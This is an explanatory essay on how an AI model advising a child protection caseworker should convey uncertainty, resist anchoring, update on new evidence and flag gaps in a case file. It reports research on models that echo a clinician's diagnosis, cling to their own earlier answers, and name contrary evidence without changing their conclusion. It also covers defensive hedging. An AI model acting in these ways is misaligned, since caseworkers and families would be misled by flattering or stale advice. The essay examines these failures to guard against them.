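| On all 100 pieces of advice | 48 | 12 |
| Only on the 20 that are wrong | 72 | 12 |

Hedging only the wrong advice prevents the same six mistakes as hedging everything, without throwing away the 24 pieces of good advice. No assistant can do this perfectly, because it would have to know which advice is wrong, but the comparison shows why it matters more where an assistant hedges than how often.

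Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested placement directly. An AI had to pick puzzle pieces from a person's description, and that person couldn't see what it picked. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each move. The researchers varied only what the AI wrote or whether people could see the board.

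| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

The usual message did not help people tell right moves from wrong ones. When the researchers, who knew the answers, hedged only the wrong moves, people rejected most of those and still accepted most of the right ones. But when the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, some right moves were hedged, and acceptance of those moves fell from 87% to 49%. Hedging good advice can likewise lead a caseworker to reject it.

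A precise description helped even without a hedge, because people could compare what the AI had done with what they had meant and spot errors it had not flagged. This matters because a model's stated uncertainty often doesn't reflect its confusion. When Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, the models became less certain. When they added pieces that looked alike, the models picked the wrong piece more often and errors rose from 19% to 50%, but their stated uncertainty hardly changed.

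A family's file contains many details that are easy to confuse. If it mentions two men called Daniel, the assistant might attribute one man's arrest to the other with complete confidence. It should therefore state its interpretation even when it has no doubt: "I took the Daniel in the police report to be Mia's father." The caseworker may know at once that that Daniel is the grandmother's neighbour.

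The assistant should say exactly what it is unsure about, so that the caseworker can compare it with what she knows. A general warning such as "The assessment may contain errors" doesn't let her do this. The assistant could instead write, "I found only one record of the mother's drug tests, and I can't tell whether the date is when she took the test or when the result arrived." She then knows which page to check, and if she settles the question, she doesn't need to trust the rest of the summary any less.

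The puzzle study supports this only indirectly. Its hedges all used much the same wording, so it tested where a hedge appears, not how much detail it contains. The participants were members of the public judging recorded moves, and every move had a right answer. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with caseworkers, and the choice between adoption and guardianship may have no agreed right answer to compare with.

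In the same puzzle task, GPT-4.1 assigned an average probability of 97% to the pieces it picked, although it was right only 53% of the time. When the researchers separately asked it to spread its confidence over all the available pieces, the average fell to 55%, close to its actual accuracy. A caseworker could similarly ask the assistant how likely each explanation of a missed appointment is, including ones it hasn't mentioned, instead of asking how sure it is of its first explanation. Better-calibrated confidence won't necessarily show which answers are wrong, though. On the moves used in the human study, the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right choices from its wrong ones, although training might improve this.

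### Defensive hedging

Caseworkers have good reason to dislike hedging that protects someone else. A caseworker is already a qualified professional, so an assistant that ends every answer with "consult a qualified professional" gives her no useful information. If the plan goes wrong, the company that makes the assistant can point to the warning, and she is left with the blame.

A caseworker can recognise a defensive hedge by asking whether the same sentence would fit any other family. "Every case is different" is a defensive hedge, while "The only report on the mother's progress is four months old" describes a specific gap in the evidence. The assistant should leave out defensive hedges and state plainly what it knows. If the file contains no interview with the father, the assistant should say so rather than write that he "may not have been fully consulted".

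Defensiveness can also make a forecast too gloomy. Wilkins and Benett describe a "pessimism bias" in child protection, where fear of the worst leads people to overestimate danger. An assistant could develop a similar bias if its developers worried more about the death of a child at home than about a needless adoption. Its estimates would look cautious but be as badly calibrated as if they were too low. The assistant should give its best estimate of the risk and let the caseworker apply caution when she weighs the harms.

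An assistant can sway a caseworker even when its tone is modest. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people how strongly they believed various statements, both facts and opinions, before and after seeing an AI response. Detailed responses with a medium level of confidence changed people's beliefs the most. So an assistant that gently explains in detail why young children need a permanent home might sway the caseworker more than one that insists on adoption. If the disagreement is about standards of parenting, the assistant should say that it is a disagreement, not just soften its wording.

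### False precision

A percentage can give the impression of knowledge that nobody has. A language model will produce one for almost any question, as ChatGPT did in the Cardiff study, whether or not it has any basis for it. "A 34% chance that the mother relapses" sounds like the result of a calculation, but no study has followed enough mothers like Mia's to justify a figure that precise, or perhaps even one rounded to the nearest 10%.

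People also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Some of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought it was the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked. A caseworker who read "85% confident" that way would see no reason to open the file.

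Words are at least as ambiguous as numbers, so avoiding numbers doesn't solve the problem. If the assistant calls a relapse "quite possible", one reader may take that to mean 20% and another 60%. The threshold in the earlier example was 37.5%, so those two readers would choose opposite plans and might never discover why.

Numbers work best for the third source of uncertainty, and only when they come from a count. With each number, the assistant should give the event, the period and the group it covers. Wilkins and Benett cite Farmer (2014), who studied children returning home from care and found that 65% came back into care within five years. The assistant could report that figure and add that it describes a group, so it can't show whether Mia's mother will do better or worse than most. The same caution applies to the frequencies behind a risk score.

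Without a good count, a rough range is more honest than a single figure, and it can show whether the uncertainty affects the decision. If the threshold is 37.5%, a range of 10% to 20% would support a return wherever in that range the true figure fell. A range of 25% to 50% would include the threshold, so the evidence couldn't settle the choice. The caseworker would then need to learn more or rely on other reasons. If the assistant has no basis even for a range, it should say so.

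### Caveats that busy caseworkers skip

A practical objection is that expressing uncertainty doesn't help if nobody reads it. Chatbots already carry notices that they can make mistakes, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers anyway. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed valued links to sources but would probably not check them when in a rush, as a caseworker with 20 other families often is.

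The assistant should mention only the doubts that could change the plan or put a false statement before the court. For example, if it is unsure whether a child's grandmother can care for her for another ten years, it should say so near the top of its answer. It can probably leave out uncertainty about whether a visit in June lasted one hour or two, unless the plan relies on that detail.

The assistant should also put each doubt in the same sentence as the claim it qualifies. If the assistant drafts a paragraph for the court and lists its doubts underneath, the caseworker may copy only the paragraph. The judge would then read "The mother is engaging well with treatment" with no sign that anybody had questioned it. The assistant could instead write, "The treatment programme reports that the mother attends regularly, but the file contains no drug test results since April." The caseworker would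 have to delete the doubt deliberately to leave it out, and she could also see which results to ask for.

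## How first suggestions bias the caseworker and the assistant

An assistant that names a plan too early can steer the outcome, even if it words its doubts carefully. Suppose its first reply to Mia's caseworker is "Adoption looks like the better plan, but I would want to see the mother's drug tests." The caseworker may then read everything that arrives over the next five weeks with adoption in mind. The assistant may do the same, because it rereads its first reply before each new answer.

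### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias

Anchoring occurs when a first figure or suggestion shifts later judgements towards it, even when it carries no information. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) describes the classic experiment, in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. Before answering, people considered a number that came from spinning a wheel and so had no bearing on the answer. Those who had considered 65 gave higher estimates than those who had considered 10.

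Automation bias always involves a machine, but an anchor can come from anywhere, including a colleague or the caseworker's own first impression. Once people hold a view, confirmation bias leads them to look for facts that support it and to examine contrary facts more harshly.

Mia's caseworker could show all of these biases in one week. If she copies the assistant's false statement about the drug tests, as in the earlier example, that is automation bias. If she would have estimated a 20% chance of an unsafe return on her own, but settles on 35% after the assistant opens with 50%, she has probably anchored on its figure. If she then phones the treatment programme and asks only about missed sessions, that is confirmation bias.

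The biases overlap, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) treats anchoring on a machine's advice as one part of automation bias. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A caseworker can correct a false statement about drug tests by opening the file, but can't remove an anchor that way, because "adoption looks like the better plan" isn't a fact anyone can look up.

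### Early views in child protection

Child protection workers held on to first impressions before they had software. Munro (1999), in *Common errors of reasoning in child protection work*, analysed all 45 reports of inquiries into child abuse published in Britain between 1973 and 1994. According to a summary by the psychologist Joyce Scaife, Munro concluded that professionals' errors were predictable from research on how people simplify complex judgements. Professionals relied on a narrow range of evidence, favouring what they had to hand and overlooking important information that other professionals held.

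Munro's related article, *Avoidable and unavoidable mistakes in child protection work*, identifies one persistent error in 45 inquiry reports: social workers were slow to revise their judgements. But in 42% of the reports, the inquiry did not criticise the social workers, because a child's death doesn't prove that anyone was incompetent.

Public inquiries usually follow a tragedy, so they mostly reveal cases where caseworkers stayed too hopeful for too long. Nobody holds one when a caseworker stays too pessimistic about a mother who has recovered. We can't tell from inquiry reports how often that happens, or how often a caseworker was right to keep her first view.

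People find it hard to notice and correct their own biases. According to Community Care, a later report that Munro co-wrote therefore stressed the role of supervisors and colleagues in testing a caseworker's thinking. An assistant might help test that thinking too, but not if it supplied the caseworker's first impression.

### What a random score did to lawyers and judges

In *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making*, Trail (2024) asked about 250 American lawyers, judges and law students to act as the judge in two cases drawn from real disputes in Texas. One concerned Jonas, a ten-year-old whose mother might have neglected his medical needs, and the other concerned five-year-old Carlos. Participants rated how likely they were to take each child into state custody, place him in a foster home or leave him with his mother. They then saw a randomly assigned low, medium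 or high risk score and answered the same questions again.

On every question, participants' first answer was the best predictor of their second. But on a six-point scale, people who saw a high score still ended up roughly 0.6 to 0.9 points closer to removal than people who saw a low one. A medium score of 10 also moved five of the six answers towards removal, compared with a low score. Participants' confidence in their answers hardly changed.

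Some of this movement was reasonable. Trail told participants that the algorithm was 90% accurate, which is better than any real tool of this kind, and anyone who believed that should have taken the score seriously. The second set of questions also mentioned the score, which may have prompted people to use it. But this was an experienced group, and nearly 43% of them had worked as attorneys for at least 18 years. Even after they had already given an answer, a random score changed their views on whether a child should go home.

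Trail raises the concern that a score from the time of removal could also influence a later decision about whether to return the child. Mia's file carries this risk because it still contains the hotline score of 18. If the assistant opens its summary with that number, it gives the caseworker an irrelevant anchor.

### How often wrong advice overturns a right answer

Nobody knows the right answer for Jonas or Carlos, so we can't count errors in Trail's experiment. Pathology allows a cleaner test. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate what share of the cells in 20 images were tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, they judged half the images under time pressure.

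The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But in about 7% of assessments, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing inaccurate AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review that found similar rates, between 6% and 11%, in other medical fields. Part of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, because an expert who looks at the same image twice won't always give the same estimate.

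Researchers measure the pull of advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

In the earlier example, the caseworker would have said 20% without advice, the assistant suggested 50%, and she settled on 35%. The weight is (35 − 20) ÷ (50 − 20), or 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely.

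A weight of 0.5, which means averaging the two estimates, is sensible when they are independent and come from people of equal skill. In most studies people move only about 30% of the way towards advice, but general practitioners who saw an AI's estimates of cancer risk moved about 54%. The pathology experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much influence as their own. Its influence grew under time pressure. They made these errors no more often then, but the errors were larger. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less.

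The case for averaging depends on the two estimates being independent. Mia's assistant has read her notes, so its estimate already reflects her impressions of the mother. If she averages its estimate with her own, she counts some of those impressions twice.

Adding reasons to the advice may not protect the caseworker from bias. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

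### Letting the caseworker go first

An obvious remedy is for the caseworker to form a view before she sees the assistant's. This is one type of cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people have to think before they use its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several versions on a task about making meals healthier. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply saw each suggestion with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy hard thinking.

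In Allegheny County, child protection hotline staff can't see the risk score until they have made an initial decision. Trail explains that the county did this to stop the score from biasing them.

Giving her own answer first protects the caseworker from being anchored by the assistant's, but it may make her hold to that answer more firmly. Trail's participants stayed close to their first answers, and the Douglas County teams, who discussed each report before opening the score, almost never changed their minds. A caseworker who has typed "adoption" into a box may feel she has to defend it.

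Everett and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with a language model built for the purpose. The AI gave its opinion before the clinician in one version and after the clinician in the other. It then wrote a synthesis of where the two agreed and disagreed. Bokov and colleagues report that both orders led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did. So a clinician can benefit from AI advice without going first, at least when she also sees a synthesis that sets out the disagreements. But a plan for Mia, unlike a diagnosis, may not have a right answer that later tests can confirm.

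### What the assistant should do before it gives a view

When Mia's caseworker asks which plan to choose, the assistant should ask for her view without committing her to it: "Before I compare the plans, which way are you leaning, and what could change your mind? A sentence is enough. If you'd rather not say, I'll go straight to the comparison." The second question invites her to treat her answer as provisional and gives the assistant something specific to look for in the file.

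The assistant should then set out the case for each plan before it compares them. For Mia, it might write: "A return home could let Mia grow up with her mother, who is now in treatment. Guardianship would keep Mia with the grandmother who has cared for her for nine months and preserve her legal tie to her mother. Adoption would give her a permanent home that later disputes could hardly disturb. An extension would let you see how treatment goes before the court does anything final."

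The argument for each plan should rest on facts in the file. If a plan has little in its favour, the assistant should say so, because four equally persuasive paragraphs would mislead the caseworker as badly as a premature recommendation. She could also anchor on the plan listed first. The assistant can reduce that risk by listing the plans in an order unrelated to merit, such as from easiest to hardest to reverse, and telling her how they are ordered.

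Finally, the assistant should name what would count against the leading plan. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found some support for this with car experts, whose valuations depended less on a suggested price after they had said why that price might be wrong. If Mia's caseworker leans towards adoption, the assistant could write: "Three months of clear drug tests would count against adoption. So would a favourable parenting assessment, or a grandmother who wants to raise Mia but doesn't want to end her daughter's rights. Do you know of anything like this?"

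The timing of that list matters because a caseworker who first considers clear drug tests after they arrive can easily decide that three months was never long enough. She will find the tests harder to dismiss if she has already agreed that they would count against adoption.

Answering the first question takes a minute and reading four short cases takes a few more, which is little to ask for a decision that will shape the rest of Mia's life. These steps would be unnecessary for a caseworker who only wants to check a hearing date, and they could be dangerous in an emergency. If a child may be at risk tonight, the assistant should state the safety facts at once, without waiting for the caseworker to type an opinion. A caseworker who sees the same question every day will also learn to type "not sure" to get past it, so the assistant should ask it only for decisions that are hard to undo.

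### When the assistant echoes the caseworker

A more serious risk of asking for the caseworker's view first is that the assistant may simply repeat it. The clinicians' trial found signs of this, although the researchers had instructed the AI to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports an analysis of 58 cases from the trial. The AI's output matched all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial and the sample is small, but a gap as wide as the one for diagnoses is unlikely to be due to chance.

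Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, found a similar weakness when they tested 17 language models on medical questions. When models first declined to choose an answer and then received a suggestion, they switched to wrong suggestions almost as often as to right ones, in up to half of cases.

An assistant that behaved like this would be useless as a second opinion, because it would agree with the caseworker about as often when she was wrong as when she was right. Training against sycophancy may reduce the problem, and the agency can also design its procedures to avoid it.

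The agency's software could keep the caseworker's view and the assistant's apart until both exist. The assistant would analyse the file in a separate session that doesn't include the caseworker's opinion, and she would write down her view. The software would then show her both, with the disagreements first. A caseworker using an ordinary chatbot can do something similar by opening a new conversation and pasting in the documents without saying what she thinks.

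Even then the assistant wouldn't be fully independent, because it relies on notes the caseworker wrote. If she has already told it her view, it should say so: "I read your opinion before I wrote this, so my agreement shouldn't count as a second opinion. My disagreements may be more useful."

### How models hold on to their own answers

Self-anchoring is a model's tendency to keep its earlier answer when new evidence should change it. Each time a chatbot replies, the software normally gives it the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. So when the assistant replies on Friday, its input includes the recommendation it made on Monday, along with the caseworker's notes and the drug tests.

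*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with simple questions about the latitude of cities. A model chose between two answers, then received advice from an invented second model, along with that model's stated accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. The first model then gave a final answer. In some trials it could see its first answer, and in others the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". In another experiment, they told the model that its first answer had come from a different model.

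| What the model saw when it answered again | How often it changed the first answer |
|---|---|
| Its own first answer | 13.1% |
| "xx" in place of its first answer | 32.5% |
| The first answer, presented as another model's | 33.2% |

The model was much less likely to change its answer when that answer was shown to it. The effect disappeared when the answer was presented as somebody else's, so the presence of an answer alone doesn't explain it. Simple copying doesn't explain it either, because in a separate test with a very easy question, the researchers replaced the model's correct answer with a wrong one, and the model corrected it about three-quarters of the time.

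The same model also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, advice against that answer changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. When the answer was visible, the model still overreacted by a factor of about two, after the researchers adjusted for its bias toward that answer. Telling an assistant to change its mind more readily could therefore do harm. It might keep recommending adoption through three months of good drug tests, then drop the plan after one forceful email from the mother's lawyer.

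These figures are for Gemma 3 12B, a small model from 2025. Kumaran and colleagues found the same tendency to stick with a visible answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview, which are larger but also old now. The questions had short factual answers, so they were very different from deciding on a plan for a child.

### Answering before the facts are in

Facts about a family arrive over weeks, and language models do badly when they receive information in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models ordinary test questions a piece at a time. In one, the user asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then mentions in separate messages how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received everything in one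 message.

Early answers seem to be part of the reason. On maths and coding tasks, models averaged 30.9 out of 100 in conversations where they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the exchange, and 64.4 where they waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suggest that a model fills the gaps in an early answer with assumptions that conflict with what the user says later. They did not assign early and late answers at random, so some of the difference may come from the problems themselves. For example, models may answer early more often when a problem looks easier than it is.

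Newer models still have this problem. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models do worse when information arrives gradually, and *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) describes premature answers as a recurring failure in such conversations.

The assistant could mislead Mia's caseworker by making an assumption without telling her. For example, its first reply may recommend adoption on the assumption that the father is unavailable. When the father's sister phones two weeks later to offer Mia a home, the assistant may add the sister to the list of visitors and leave the adoption plan unchanged.

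### Recognising contrary evidence without acting on it

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested whether models retract a conclusion when they should. They wrote conversations about imaginary things with invented names so that the models could not rely on remembered facts. In each conversation, they gave the model some general rules with possible exceptions, asked whether a conclusion followed, and then added new facts one at a time.

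Nearly all of the nine models accepted supporting facts more readily than contrary ones. GPT-5.1 had the strongest bias. On tasks about rules with exceptions, when a new fact should have overturned its "yes" answer, it revised the answer correctly only 3.5% of the time. Its bias was much smaller on simpler tasks about categories.

Some models correctly identified contrary evidence but often did not change their conclusions. GPT-5 mini correctly labelled a new fact as weakening the conclusion 95% of the time, but changed the conclusion only 20% of the time. An assistant with this fault could tell Mia's caseworker that a good parenting assessment "weakens the case for adoption" and then recommend adoption in the next paragraph. The caseworker would have to check whether the conclusion had changed, because the discussion of the evidence could be sound even if it had not.

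Qwen3-32B normally did 67 percentage points better on supporting facts than on contrary ones, and reasoning at length before answering cut this gap to about one point. But GPT-5 mini also reasons before it answers, and its gap was 67 points. The reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested also got lost as badly as the others. An agency therefore can't assume that a reasoning model will revise its conclusions properly.

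Several newer models have replaced GPT-5.1 since then. Jhang (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, among others, in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Irrelevant numbers had little effect on those two models, and when a question stated the figures they needed, their updated probabilities were almost exactly right. An adviser's recommendation still strongly affected their judgements, although a model has good reason to listen to an informed adviser. Jhang put each question in a fresh conversation, so the results don't show whether the newer models are still biased towards their own earlier answers.

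### Starting again with all the facts

A fresh conversation may also be the best remedy. Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same facts in several ways. It scored 59 when the facts arrived gradually, 77 when the user then restated them all at the end, and 91 when a new conversation began with the full list. Restating the facts recovered about half of the loss, probably because the model's earlier attempts were still in the conversation and misled it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this explanation. On maths problems that arrived in pieces, models recovered some of their lost accuracy when the researchers removed the models' own earlier replies.

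When important new evidence arrives, the assistant should reassess the plans from a dated list of facts that leaves out its earlier recommendation. Software could do this automatically. The assistant can then compare the new assessment with the old one and explain any change: "Last week I thought adoption had the stronger case. I had assumed that nobody on the father's side could care for Mia, and his sister's call shows that I was wrong to assume that."

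The caseworker can help by saying exactly where the assistant went wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that models struggle to correct themselves without outside help but can often fix an error once told where it is. "You assumed the father's family can't help, but nobody has asked them" is likely to work better than "Are you sure?", which can lead the assistant to abandon a good answer as readily as a bad one.

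### How far a good assessment should move the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the caseworker a standard for judging whether an assistant has changed its estimate too little or too much. Under the rule, the new estimate depends on the old one and on how much more likely the new evidence would be if one possibility were true rather than the other.

Suppose the caseworker and the assistant put the chance that Mia's return would be unsafe at 30%. A parenting assessor then watches Mia and her mother together and writes a favourable report. Suppose also that assessors write such reports for 78% of families where a return would be safe and 20% of families where it would be unsafe. These invented figures make a favourable report 3.9 times as likely if Mia's return would be safe as if it would be unsafe.

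The odds that a return is unsafe start at 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Dividing by 3.9 gives 0.11. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, so the chance that the return is unsafe is 0.11 ÷ 1.11, or about 10%. The calculation is easier to follow with 100 families like Mia's.

| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return would be safe | 55 | 15 | 70 |
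| Return would be unsafe | 6 | 24 | 30 |

Of the 61 families with a favourable report, a return would be unsafe for 6, or about 10%. An assistant that called the report "encouraging" but lowered its estimate of the risk only to 25% would have anchored on its first estimate.

That error could change the plan. In the earlier example, an unsafe return did 100 units of harm, so the report lowers the expected harm of a return from 30 to 10. If guardianship with the grandmother has an expected harm of 20, the report makes a return the better plan. An assistant whose estimate stayed at 25% would still favour guardianship.

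The table also shows that a return would be unsafe for 24 of the 39 families with an unfavourable report, so such a report should raise the estimate from 30% to roughly 60%. The assistant can work out both results before the report arrives and tell the caseworker what each would mean, so that neither of them can later play down an unwelcome report.

The arithmetic is easy, but the ratio of 3.9 is hard to estimate. No study gives it for a mother like Mia's, and it depends on how good the assessment was. If assessors wrote favourable reports for 60% of the unsafe families, perhaps because they visited once for an hour, the ratio would be only 1.3, and the estimate should fall from 30% to about 25%.

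A small change is therefore not always a sign of anchoring. The assistant should explain the size of the change: "I've lowered my estimate only slightly, because the assessor saw Mia and her mother together once, on a visit arranged in advance." The caseworker can challenge that reason if she knows, for example, that the assessor visited four times and that three of the reports are missing from the file.

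### When the assistant's summary comes back as evidence

An assistant can also change its view too much because it counts the same evidence twice, and its own writing makes this more likely. Suppose it summarises the favourable report as "The mother is able to meet Mia's needs", and the caseworker pastes that sentence into the case record. Six months later, another caseworker gives the assistant the whole file in a new conversation. The assistant now finds an assessor's report and a case record that agree, and nothing in the record shows that the sentence came from the report.

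If the assistant treats them as independent, it will apply the 3.9 twice, and the estimate will fall from 30% to 10% and then to about 3%. The assistant would then be telling the court, based on a single report, that a return is very safe.

Repetition can harm a parent in the same way. A mother might once tell a caseworker that her drug use "wasn't that bad", and the assistant might turn this into "The mother has a history of minimising her drug use." That sentence could pass from the case notes into the court report, and then into the papers the parenting assessor reads before meeting her. The file would then contain three professional documents that describe the mother's attitude in the same way, all based on one remark, and the assessor's opinion would no longer be independent.

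This danger follows from how files grow, and no experiment has shown how common it is in child protection. Research on self-anchoring gives one reason to take it seriously. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, a model stopped favouring its earlier answer when it believed the answer was another model's. A summary that the assistant wrote appears in the case record under the caseworker's name, so the assistant may not favour it as its own. But the assistant also has no reason to discount the summary, and may accept it as the observation of someone who was in the room.

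The agency can prevent much of this by labelling every passage the assistant wrote with its date and the documents it drew on. When the assistant reads a file, it should trace each claim to its first source and count that source once. For example, it could tell the caseworker, "The claim that the mother minimises her drug use appears in three documents, but all three seem to rely on one remark in the notes from a March visit. Has anybody else heard her say something similar?"

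## How the assistant should flag missing information

An assistant could trace every claim in Mia's file to its source and still mislead her caseworker, because the most important fact may be missing from the file. Nobody has interviewed the father, and the file doesn't show whether the grandmother is well enough to raise a child. A language model works from the text it receives, so it can easily write a confident comparison of the plans without mentioning either gap.

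### Four ways a fact can be missing

A fact may be missing because nobody asked, because somebody asked but the answer never reached the file, because the record is wrong, or because people disagree. The case of Sara Sharif, a ten-year-old English girl, includes all four. Her father and stepmother murdered her in August 2023 after two years of abuse. An independent review of the authorities' work appeared in November 2025.

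In March 2023, Sara's school reported a golf-ball-sized bruise on her cheek. According to BBC News' *Lack of trust and racism concerns*, the social worker did not check what the police knew about the family or ask the school why a child who loved singing had become quiet. The social worker might have learned both by phoning the police and the school.

Four years earlier, a social worker had prepared a report for the court deciding where Sara should live. *Sara Sharif*, a summary by the training provider SSS Learning, notes that health checks with the family doctor came back blank. A blank reply doesn't show whether the doctor had nothing to report or never looked, so somebody has to ask again.

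Sara's family had moved, and the school put the new address on its form, but the council's system still had the old one. The day before she died, staff who went to check on her visited the old home. A wrong entry is harder to notice than a missing one because the file looks complete.

Sara Sharif's father falsely told the social worker that she had marks from hospital machinery after her premature birth. The Transparency Project's *Sara Sharif what we now know from the safeguarding review* (2025) reports the review's finding that staff did not respond adequately to the bruising and the inconsistent explanations for it.

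When accounts conflict, the assistant should give each one with its source and date, rather than choosing one without saying so. This matters especially when a child withdraws an allegation. *Summary of the National review into child sexual abuse* (2024), from the British children's charity NSPCC, describes practitioners who often treated a retraction as evidence that the abuse had not happened, without exploring why the child had changed her account. An assistant could write, "She told her teacher in May that her uncle had hurt her, and told a social worker in June that it wasn't true. I can't find any note of why her account changed."

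The table shows what each kind of gap might look like in Mia's file.

| What went wrong | Possible example | What the caseworker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | No one has interviewed the father | Interview him |
| The answer never reached the file | The caseworker asked about the grandmother's health but left it out of her notes | Add what she remembers and when she heard it, or ask again |
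| The record is wrong | The file gives the day a drug test result arrived as the day of the test | Check with the laboratory |
| People disagree | The mother says she has relapsed once, and the grandmother says three times | Set out both accounts and look for independent evidence |

When a file doesn't mention a grandmother's health, the assistant often can't tell whether nobody asked or somebody forgot to write down the answer. The assistant should therefore ask the caseworker: "I can't find anything about the grandmother's health. Has anybody asked her?"

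Sometimes the missing information is already in the file. Surrey children's services held records of violence by Sara's father but did not review them thoroughly before writing to the court. He was supposed to complete a programme for domestic abusers before seeing his children unsupervised, and nobody reminded the judge of that history. An assistant may be most useful in such cases, since it can search a long file in minutes. The review of Sara's case suggested exploring whether AI could help agencies assess the information they hold.

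### Why "no record of violence" doesn't mean "no violence"

A baby in England, known as Child AL, suffered serious injuries at home at 25 days old. The father had a significant history of domestic abuse, including prison sentences. Some agencies knew about it, but they had no shared view of the danger. The *Child AL Final Briefing Paper* (2026) credits staff with asking routinely about domestic abuse, so asking does not ensure that an agency finds out about it.

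Finding no record of violence is evidence that a family is safe, and that evidence is stronger when the search was more likely to find any violence that had occurred. Suppose there has been violence in 30 of 100 families, the agency's own files mention it in 12 of those 30, and every record is accurate. The other 88 families have no record, but 18 of them have had violence. Suppose also that checking police records and interviewing both parents privately would raise the number of these cases found from 12 to 27.

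| Where the caseworker looked | Violent families she would find | Chance of violence if she finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 30 | 30% |
| The agency's own files | 12 of 30 | 20% |
| The agency's files, police records and private interviews | 27 of 30 | 4% |

These figures are invented, but they show why the phrase "no record of violence" is unhelpful, since it could describe any row of the table. The assistant should say where it looked: "I found no mention of violence in the documents you gave me. They don't include a police check, and I found no sign that anyone has spoken to Mia's mother alone, so I can't tell you whether there has been any violence."

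A summary can easily lose the distinction between missing information and a finding of no concern. If "The file doesn't mention violence" becomes "There are no concerns about violence", the next reader will assume that someone looked into it. Allegheny County's software had a similar problem when failed searches returned zero, as though the family had no history.

### Gaps that recur in child protection files

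When a child dies or is seriously harmed in England, local agencies may commission a review of what went wrong. These reviews describe the same gaps in information year after year, so an assistant can check any case file for them.

The child's own account is often missing. The NSPCC's *Voice of the child* (2024), which draws on reviews published between 2019 and 2023, found that professionals did not always see children alone or ask what they thought, and sometimes accepted what parents said on the children's behalf. Some wrote down their interpretation of a child's words instead of the words themselves. *The voice of the child*, by Ofsted, England's children's services inspectorate, found much the same in 67 reviews from 2010.

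Mia is too young to give an account in words, but the NSPCC counts a child's play, gestures and behaviour with her parents as part of her voice. It also warns against learning about very young children only from conversations with their parents. The assistant might ask, "The report in your notes that Mia is upset after visits comes from her grandmother. Have you watched Mia with her mother? If so, what did Mia do when her mother arrived and left?"

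Information about fathers and other male carers is also often missing. The NSPCC's *Unseen men* describes how professionals overlooked both men who were a danger to a child and men who could have protected the child. Enfield Council's *Engaging Fathers* summarises a 2021 national review of injuries to babies, which found that many health professionals never asked mothers who the father was. Mia's father could be a threat to her or could offer her a home, and her file supports neither view.

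Information about the wider family is often missing too. Records and assessments did not always include siblings who could have described life at home. In Sara's case, nobody preparing the 2019 report contacted her older half-sibling's social worker. Sara's mother, who was Polish, almost never had an interpreter, which limited what she could tell the court.

These reviews, like the inquiries Munro analysed, usually follow a tragedy, so family strengths are harder to study through them. The reviews can also miss the same things as the files. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *Safeguarding reviews silent on Black, Asian and Mixed Heritage children* examined reviews covering 53 children and criticised their silence on race.

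Missing evidence of a parent's strengths can look like the parent's failure even when the agency caused the gap. "The mother has not shown that she can care for Mia overnight" sounds like a criticism, but the agency may never have allowed an overnight visit. The assistant should say who could have produced the evidence: "Mia hasn't spent a night with her mother since the overdose, so the file can't show how her mother would manage. Has the agency considered allowing an overnight visit?"

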